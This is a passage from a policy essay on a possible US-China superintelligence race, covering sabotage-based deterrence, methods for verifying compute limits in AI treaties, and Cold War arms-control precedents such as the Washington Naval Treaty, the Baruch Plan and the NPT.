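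Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, which makes hacking much less useful. A physical attack on the weapons would probably miss some warheads, perhaps dozens. The rival might also see the attack coming and launch first.

The warhead numbers support Delaney's view. Outside estimates in 2025 gave China about 600 nuclear warheads. If an attack disabled 95 per cent of them, 30 would remain, and an American president would have to risk dozens of cities by relying on missile defences that had never faced a real attack. The president couldn't rehearse the operation against the actual Chinese arsenal and would be relying on the judgement of an AI system that was a few months old. Some leaders might take that risk, but it seems too confident to call the advantage decisive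 in advance.

The quicker route depends entirely on hacking, while sensors, drones and interceptors need materials and factories, which even a very capable AI would take time to obtain. New factories are also harder to hide than new software. Chan and colleagues note that experiments and supply chains could slow technological progress even after AI becomes superhuman in general, and that it might become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before then. If a cheater needed five months to build superintelligence and six more to build what it designed, a breakout would take 11 months and would fail if detection and response took the seven months allowed above.

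A threat to use nuclear weapons is believable in response to an invasion or an attack on the arsenal, but much less so when a rival's economy is simply growing ten times as fast. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it stops being a great power, and an economic boom in the United States could bring that about without any fighting. This would take years, giving other countries much longer to respond than they would have in Aschenbrenner's breakout. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be nearly powerless against a United States with superintelligence. Chinese leaders who believed that would fear American cheating even if Delaney is right about nuclear deterrence.

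### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining term in the breakout condition is the time others need to respond. They could restart their own programmes, but they would start behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a quicker response. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build something that could dominate it, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

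The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a country that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterward it may have no way to threaten that rival.

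Delaney breaks the proposal down into three claims and gives his own odds for each, assuming that the United States is ahead:

- China will expect the United States to leave it nearly powerless if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will sabotage American projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

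Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that threats or acts of sabotage delay American AI by six months or more. The same estimates imply about a one in six chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. They are one person's guesses, but anyone who finds the first figure appealing should also consider the second.

Delaney sees several reasons why China might not attack. It would fear retaliation, and it might still expect to catch up without attacking. The United States might also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Using a nuclear weapon crosses a clear line, but AI research becomes automated gradually. He replies that vague threats can still deter, and that China could show where its limits were by starting with minor measures and leaving time for talks. That is plausible, though it assumes the United States would see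 the minor measures as a warning and not as the start of a war.

### The difficulty of seeing a bid for dominance

A government can only sabotage a project it knows about, so Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted rivals to watch each other's chips and data centres in particular. AI Frontiers objects that better algorithms can matter just as much and are much harder to see from outside. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington with a model that nobody would have spotted by counting chips, because it needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

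Monitoring a rival's AI research is also difficult because a breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence services to understand it, and because research is spread across many companies and sites. The spying that lets a government monitor a rival also lets it steal the rival's methods, so the rival can't easily tolerate the spying and has good reason to spread false information about its progress.

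Missing a real attempt to break out could mean losing everything, which pushes governments towards acting on weak evidence and would probably lead to many mistakes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival is secretly trying to break out, and that intelligence services would notice a real attempt 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. These numbers are invented and fairly generous, but about seven alarms in ten would be false. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is racing ahead, and attack what turns out to be an ordinary cloud computing project.

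Each side would know that the other might make such a mistake. A government that expected an attack on its AI programme would be tempted to strike first, and its rival would know that too. So although sabotage could shorten the response to a real breakout, it could also make war more likely when nobody is cheating. It would not shorten detection, which took four of the seven months in the opening example.

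A treaty could make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous. If both countries had declared their large data centres and agreed on what they could do there, each government would have less need to guess what the other was doing, and could ask for an explanation before it did anything drastic. The threat of sabotage could also make the treaty more stable, because a country caught cheating would lose its project as well as its reputation.

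### Bargaining while both sides still hope to win

The threat of sabotage gives the two countries a reason to negotiate even if neither has given up hope of winning. In the toy race, no deal was possible when the United States gave itself an 80 per cent chance of winning and China gave itself 50 per cent. If each also believed that its rival had a 60 per cent chance of wrecking a project that was about to succeed, the United States would lower its estimate of its own chance to 32 per cent, and China would lower its to 20 per cent. These add up to only 52 per cent, so both could do better by agreeing to share what is at stake, even before counting the risk of catastrophe.

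In this example, China and the United States each still think they could win a fair race, but each has concluded that the other wouldn't let it win. Aschenbrenner also expects a losing China to consider sabotage, but he treats this as a reason to offer a deal once an American victory is clear. If the threat is believable, it should give both sides a reason to make a deal much earlier, while the race is still close.

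The deal would probably have to bind both countries. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacked American projects while still racing. But he thinks that if China were frightened enough to consider sabotage, it would also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown. Americans would still have plenty to gain, since most of what they want from AI doesn't require China to become powerless.

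This kind of bargain requires both sides to stay vulnerable, which governments usually dislike. If the United States came to believe it could protect its AI projects, it would again put its chance of winning at 80 per cent and lose much of its reason to negotiate, while China would be no less afraid than before. A president who wanted an agreement might therefore have to leave the country's AI projects open to attack deliberately, which would be hard to explain to Congress.

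There is also no record of threats of sabotage working. Neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI programme, and neither has acted as if it expected such an attack to force it into a treaty. Governments may become more afraid later, if AI research begins to speed itself up. Chan and colleagues warn that even modest leads could then become decisive, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first. They want governments to decide beforehand whether and how to deter each other, and to develop ways of checking an agreement before they need one.

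Delaney reaches a similar view by considering what would happen if threats of sabotage forced the two countries to slow down. Either could still attempt a secret breakout, and each would feel pressure to cheat first unless it could confirm that the other was complying. Both countries, including the one that was ahead, would then have a strong interest in good inspections.

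## Whether each side could check the other's compliance

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was his AI czar until May, thinks the United States cannot hold China to a promise about AI. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted him as telling Fox News in September, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He contrasted this with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he predicted that the Chinese would "race ahead" if American companies paused.

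Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Sacks has a point about verification, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the computers inside are calculating. But some promises about AI are far easier to check than others.

Two reports examine the possible methods in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was published by MIRI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not been formally peer reviewed. Both reports assume a very capable cheater. Scher and Thiergart allow for a government that spends billions of dollars on evading inspectors, but they also assume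 that leaders badly want an agreement, which is optimistic about Washington in 2026.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Inspectors need something physical to count, and AI chips suit this much better than electricity, which has too many other uses, or new algorithms, which take up almost no space. The chips are specialised and expensive, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them in sites that use a lot of power. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. These plants depend on equally specialised machines, so governments that tracked both the plants and the machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

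Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheater might not need a large building.

Finding the chips is only part of the job. Baker and colleagues divide it into four questions:

1. Did the declared chips do the work that their owner declared?
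2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do work that the owner left out?
4. Does anyone have a large cluster that nobody declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would presumably do so in whatever way inspectors were least able to detect. If it could easily build a secret data centre, even perfect monitoring of every known one would achieve little.

### Finding the chips

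A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, and owners would update it after every sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. New chips could enter the register at the factory, but millions of older ones are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Small gaps in the register could matter a great deal. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Missing 1 per cent of those would leave 15,000 to 20,000 chips unregistered.

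Inspectors could check the register by visiting data centres and looking for a random sample of the chips listed at each site. If a company had secretly moved 1,000 chips out of a site that should hold 100,000, inspectors who looked for 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved only 100, the chance would fall to about a quarter, and inspectors would need to look for about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again.

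Between inspections, cameras and guards could make it difficult to remove chips. Governments could also move AI chips into fewer buildings, where their owners could still use them remotely. All of this could start now if both countries let inspectors in, but inspecting declared sites wouldn't reveal a site that nobody suspects.

Each side could use satellite photographs, infrared images and records of power use to decide where else to look. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. Scher and Thiergart think a search for data centres might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement, because a determined government could hide a site from them. AI chips also look much like other computers from a distance.

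Chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This would spare both countries many visits. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a major government, and thought secure chips were at least two years away.

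### Checking what the chips are doing

The most direct method is for each chip to keep a signed record of the code and data it runs. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced some of the necessary security features. But the inspected government would hold the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers could attack them in private, and hardware security has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had been officially certified to a high standard.

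China and the United States would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country. If the chips turned out to have flaws that software couldn't fix, replacing them would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

The two countries could avoid some of these problems by attaching separate devices that both had examined. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the work the owner had declared. Engineers could fit simple taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough ones would require new designs for equipment right next to the chips.

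Sensors that measure power use could support something like a financial audit. The developer would declare every computing job and keep detailed records, including copies of the model at various stages of training. Inspectors would repeat random stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results roughly matched. They would then add up the computation that all the declared jobs needed and compare the total with an estimate, based on the sensor readings, of how much the chips did. If the chips did much more than the declared jobs needed, that would suggest secret work.

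This comparison could never be exact. If it were accurate to within 5 per cent, a country could secretly use the equivalent of 500 chips at a site with 10,000. Those chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two months. Baker and colleagues therefore think these devices suit treaties that can tolerate a little undeclared work. Even then, the inspectors might need a device for every chip, which could mean making and installing millions of them.

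Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler safeguard that limits the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but send very little outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a large model. Inspectors would have to see the equipment and keep monitoring it, but they wouldn't have to see any code.

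Tamper-proof processors attached to existing chips could do more, including enforcing the rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that only reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

### Employees, whistleblowers and spies

Building a frontier model takes hundreds of people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, by Baker and colleagues' count, and neither list is likely to include everyone who maintained the data centres. Inspectors could learn about violations from these people without any new technology. A treaty could require companies to let inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, with questions limited to compliance so that the meetings don't turn into espionage. Some employees might report a violation deliberately, perhaps anonymously or for a reward,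 and others might reveal one by contradicting their colleagues.

It is hard to know how well whistleblowing would work. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would take a great risk, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison for doing the same. Both countries would have to make such reports legal and convince their own citizens that they would not be punished for making them.

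A government could also restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, which will get easier as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. Someone planning a violation could remove that behaviour, but then at least one more person would know about the plan.

Intelligence agencies can look for cheating without the other government's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The United States and China could each use their own spies and wouldn't have to rely on an international inspector's word. But an agency may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source, which would make it harder to win support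 for a penalty.

| Method | Readiness | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and supply records | Under a year for a register | New chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Older chips that nobody recorded |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Available now | Large sites | Small or well-hidden sites, and what any site is doing |
| Inspections and cameras | Available now, given access | Chips missing from declared sites | Sites that nobody suspects |
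| Security features on chips | At least two years for secure location reports, with harder problems unsolved for records of use | The code and data that a chip runs | Tampering by a capable government |
| Network taps and sensors | Still at the research stage | Undeclared work at known sites | Small amounts of work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start with little preparation | Any violation that enough people know about | Projects with a small, loyal staff |
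| National intelligence | Available now | Violations of any kind, even without cooperation | Whatever the other side protects well |

### How the six layers support one another

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features on chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Supply records and inspections help complete the technical layers. Each layer, if governments fully built it, is meant to be enough on its own for inspectors to answer all four of their questions.

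Evading one layer of verification would also increase the risk of being caught by another. To defeat a chip's security features, a government would need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them might disclose the violation. If it hid a data centre from satellites by building it in an unusual place, it might have to hire specialist contractors, who might also disclose it.

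Several independent sources of evidence would greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of deterrence by sabotage, about seven alarms in ten were false. Suppose governments had six such sources, each as good as the intelligence services in that example, and acted only when at least four indicated an attempt. They would catch about 90 per cent of real attempts, and fewer than three alarms in 100 would be false.

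This assumes that the six sources fail independently, which is optimistic. Baker and colleagues call them largely independent, but the three that rely on people seem to share a weakness, because a small and loyal team could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the spying at the same time. Only three sources would then be left, so four could never agree.

Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that cheaters could probably get around all three technical layers of verification until engineers made substantial progress. A treaty that took effect soon would therefore rely mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

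When the evidence is unclear, governments would need options between ignoring it and bombing a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation. A government that was still unsatisfied could demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips or impose a partial penalty. A cheater might use these steps to stall, so a treaty would need to set deadlines for them.

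### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

How good the checks have to be depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which has very different consequences for a low limit and a high one:

- They reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.
- They reach 10²⁶ operations in 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months.

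In the earlier breakout example, other countries needed seven months to detect and stop a secret programme. They would stop this cluster before it reached 10²⁶ operations, but far too late to keep it from reaching 10²⁴. A hidden cluster would need about 13,600 chips to reach the higher limit in seven months. For equal protection at the lower limit, other countries would have to make sure that nobody could hide more than about 136 chips. Those chips would draw less than 100 kilowatts before cooling, which would be hard to notice on a city's power grid.

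Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. In this example, verification would have to leave a cheater with no more than 100 chips instead of 10,000.

A lower limit is safer in principle because it would catch weaker models, but it is also much harder to enforce. The MIRI draft would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Baker and colleagues took on the easier task of detecting projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips working for three months would do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the MIRI draft's limit. Their conclusion that governments could eventually trust verification therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the MIRI draft. Sacks's objection is also much stronger against the draft than against a treaty that only has to catch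 very large training runs.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in a little more than four years. The hidden cluster could then train it in three days. The smallest cluster that could train the same model in seven months would shrink from about 13,600 chips to 4,500 after one year and 1,500 after two. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

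Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a particular capability forever. They think it could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread. Limits on making chips and on large experiments could give them more time, but would have serious drawbacks. The MIRI draft would also ban some research, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few researchers with a good idea than thousands of chips.

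### Reassuring a rival without giving away secrets

A government might refuse inspections even if they worked. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom limit their weapons mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove a country's compliance would often also reveal enough to help a rival attack it. They found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

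Their explanation differs from Aschenbrenner's. On their account, two governments that both want a limit and have no hope of winning the race might still fail to agree on what the inspectors could see. If that is the obstacle, a larger American lead wouldn't remove it and might make things worse, since a weaker China would have more reason to fear what American inspectors learned.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe applied this reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argued that an agreement depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses look alike, and doing so exposes the secrets of many companies and military units if the technology is widespread. Agreements are hardest when both problems occur together,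 and AI seems to be a clear example. The same model can write software for a bank or an air force, possibly in the same data centre.

However, some limits on AI don't require inspectors to tell military from civilian uses. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to military and civilian developers alike, so inspectors would only have to know how much computation went into training. They could check the connections between chips at a military site without learning what the chips were calculating. By contrast, checking the Shenzhen understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions might require Chinese officers to watch American commanders use AI during an operation, and it is hard to imagine either army allowing that.

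Inspectors at a military site would still learn where it was and how many chips it held, which could help a rival that was planning sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is encouraging, but each superpower expected to be able to retaliate after an attack on its bases. A country that lost its main AI data centres might not recover in time to stay in the race.

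A treaty that limited what models can do would require inspectors to test the models. McBride and Thierer doubted that companies would let foreigners near their models and code, but a technology called confidential computing might let inspectors run tests without that access. It runs a program that both sides have approved, using data that each side keeps secret from the other. China could test whether an American model gave dangerous help with biology and receive only a pass or a fail. The Chinese testers wouldn't see the model, and the Americans wouldn't see the questions, so they couldn't prepare the model for them.

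The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows the basic idea works between organisations that want to cooperate. It is weaker evidence about the United States and China, because Baker and colleagues think a skilled attacker could probably break the current versions.

If neither government trusted the chips, they could build a small, isolated computing centre for the tests. The inspecting country would supply and operate the machines to guard against tampering, while the country under inspection would control the area around them to guard against leaks. Its guards could search people for storage devices as they left, block radio signals and check that only the agreed results came out.

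Even test results reported only as pass or fail would reveal something about a country's AI capability. If a treaty set a ceiling on capability and raised it every year, the results would gradually show how close each country was to the ceiling. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such knowledge can make a race more dangerous, but the competitors in the model had no agreement to restrain them. Under a treaty, knowing that a rival was below the ceiling would probably be reassuring.

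### Who is building the tools

Most of the technical methods still need a lot of research, and most of the problems Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. This is because ordinary computer security assumes that a customer can trust at least some of the companies involved, while inspectors in China or the United States might have to assume that the chip designer, the data centre and the government were all working together to deceive them. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for tamper-proof chip guarantees in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work after an announcement in 2025. That is less than the cost of 500 H100s at the price they give.

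The incident channel and the dialogue that Washington announced in September 2026 don't require any of this equipment, but Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could use it. The two governments could try a confidential test on an older model that neither would mind losing, or fit sensors to a few hundred ordinary chips and let each other's engineers try to fool the sensors. Baker and colleagues recommend running small pilots like these, then trying hard to break the devices, before anyone manufactures them in large numbers. Neither government would have to limit its AI development to take part, and each would learn how easily its own engineers could cheat.

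## What brought the United States and the Soviet Union to agreements

To support his prediction about China, Aschenbrenner argues that American leadership in nuclear technology made non-proliferation possible, and that the same approach would work for AI. The Cold War record supports at least two other explanations of why rivals bargain. They may be so close to parity that neither expects to win, or both may have been badly frightened.

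Each explanation suggests a different policy for Washington. If rivals bargain after losing hope of dominance, the United States should build the largest lead it can. If they bargain at parity, a larger lead could delay an agreement. If they bargain out of fear, the size of the lead may matter less than whether both governments believe in the danger.

### Japan accepts a smaller fleet

Critics of AI treaties often cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan later left. The treaty should also be a good example for Aschenbrenner, because Japan accepted a smaller navy than its main rival's.

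After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building battleships under their wartime programmes, and Britain had to try to keep up. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article by the historian Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes the race as a serious financial burden on all three. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries build no new battleships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of the American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's calculations were similar, so the Americans insisted on 60 per cent.

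The Americans were also reading Japan's telegrams. Their codebreakers deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, and knew the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits the decrypts with helping to get Japan to accept that minimum.

In return, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, obtained a promise that none of the three countries would further fortify their islands in the Pacific. Without stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes thought he was giving up little, because he didn't expect Congress to pay for the bases.

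So Japan had not lost hope when it signed. Britain comes closer to Aschenbrenner's description, although it started with the largest navy. Japan's delegates put the existing British, American and Japanese naval strengths at 147 to 100 to 70.5. Nakatani explains that Britain gave up this lead because it might have come third if the race had continued. In exchange, it received equality with the United States, a much better offer than Aschenbrenner would make to China.

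The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each navy could watch the others' shipyards. Some countries did later understate the weight of smaller ships. The three navies also began to compete in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Kato had overruled Japanese officers who objected to the ratio, but by 1930 such officers were openly challenging the limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936. A future Chinese government might also abandon an unequal AI agreement, even if the leaders who signed it thought it a good bargain.

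### A nuclear monopoly that produced no agreement

The United States had its largest nuclear lead just after the Second World War. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. This four-year lead was twice as long as the one Aschenbrenner wants in AI.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an international authority would control the materials and plants needed to make bombs, and no member of the Security Council could veto the "immediate and certain" punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States would eliminate its stockpile only after the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

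Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons, including the American ones, and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither government changed its position much over the next six months. On 31 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

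Stalin did make one concession in private. His scientific adviser Dmitri Skobeltsyn had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspections altogether. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Sounding reasonable carried little risk for him, because in August 1945 he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew President Truman wouldn't give up American weapons either.

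An American offer to stop making bombs first might not have helped. A Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that Moscow would not accept inspections even if the United States stopped making bombs, according to the Department of Energy.

Stalin refused because he still expected to catch up, which fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a rival will not bargain while it has hope. But his response weakens the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument. Stalin was four years behind and ruled a country that had just lost more than 20 million people in a war, yet instead of concluding that his only option was to negotiate, he tried harder to build his own bomb.

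The American lead may also have been too small. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, by its own later count, which was not enough to force terms on a country the size of the Soviet Union. A four-year lead might matter far more in a race where AI systems improve themselves. Even so, American leaders would have to convince Xi that his position was hopeless before his scientists proved otherwise, which Truman never managed with Stalin.

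### What the Cuban crisis changed

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The United States was far ahead, with about 25,000 nuclear warheads. Outside estimates put the Soviet total at a little over 3,000, few of which could reach American cities. A State Department history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, records that as part of the settlement, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in exchange for the United States removing its own from Turkey. Washington kept its part of the trade secret at the time.

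During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, which was dangerous when either side might have been about to attack. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the first hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The agreement limited no weapons, so neither side had to check the other's compliance. The hotline's successors still operate.

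The test ban took more work. The two countries and Britain had been discussing one since 1958, partly because people feared radioactive fallout in milk and other food. The talks had stalled over inspections. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three.

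In the summer of 1963, the negotiators stopped trying to settle this disagreement and left underground tests out of the treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's borders. The negotiators finished in less than two weeks, and the U.S. Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It is still in force.

Fear explains these agreements better than the balance of power does. The United States was far ahead both before the Cuban missile crisis and in 1963, but by then both leaders had seen how a war might start. The Soviet Union negotiated while it was behind and still trying hard to catch up. It began a large missile build-up and reached rough parity with the United States by about 1970. According to the common summary of Aschenbrenner's argument, a rival won't negotiate in that position.

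But the frightened governments agreed to little. Both carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The test ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. An AI accident might similarly lead Trump and Xi to ban one visibly dangerous practice and leave their companies free to continue the rest.

### Who accepted non-proliferation

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, in the speech later known as "Atoms for Peace". The United States then supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, which promised not to use them for weapons. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote nuclear power and check those promises.

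The United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly when it obtained the deal that Aschenbrenner has in mind. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb four years before Eisenhower's speech, and Britain had tested one in 1952. The help also had mixed results. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

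The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. All other members could not acquire them and had to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. In August 1967, they presented identical texts to a disarmament conference they co-chaired in Geneva. The Soviet government was especially afraid of a West German bomb, and the United States helped reassure it by dropping a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. Both governments also worried that local wars could turn nuclear if many more countries had the bomb. At the time,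 the United States had about 29,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 9,000.

The treaty has done well by the standards of arms control. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Aschenbrenner is right that American power did much to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could do without their own bombs partly because the United States promised to defend them, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards one. Access to peaceful nuclear technology also benefited countries that couldn't build reactors by themselves.

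None of these countries was a peer of the United States, however. The Soviet Union, the only rival that came close, helped write the rules and exempted itself from most of them. It didn't need American reactors, and the NPT put no ceiling on its arsenal. American leadership therefore helped restrain weaker countries, many of them allies, and the Soviet Union backed the effort because it benefited too. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner applies the precedent to China, which resembles the Soviet Union of 1968 far more than it resembles West Germany. He would be asking China to accept a junior position without the protection of an American alliance.

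The NPT is better compared to an agreement in which the United States and China jointly keep the most dangerous AI away from everyone else. Neither would have to lose the AI race first, and both could want the agreement for their own reasons. But it would not slow their own AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their combined nuclear arsenals for almost two decades after signing the NPT.

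### Parity, satellites and the treaties of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their own nuclear arsenals only after the Soviet Union had caught up. In 1964, when the United States was well ahead, President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. Moscow refused because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks started in November 1969, as the two approached parity.

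In May 1972, the talks produced two agreements. One, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and a clear lead in fitting several warheads onto each missile. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

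A country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first. In the ABM Treaty, each government therefore agreed to limit its defences and remain vulnerable, so that the other would feel less need to attack or to build more missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, so a president might also be able to persuade Congress to leave American AI projects open to sabotage.

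Both countries relied on their own satellites to check compliance, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them. This worked fairly well for silos and submarines because they are large. But a satellite couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit them, so both countries responded to the freeze on launchers by adding warheads.

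Parity was probably not the only cause. The United States was ahead in missile defence technology, and in August 1969, three months before the talks opened, the Senate narrowly allowed the Nixon administration to go ahead with a new defence system. Some officials thought this decision made Moscow more willing to limit defences. If they were right, being behind in one technology helped the Soviet Union reach a deal once it was roughly equal overall. It also had something to trade, because it was building missiles faster than the United States.

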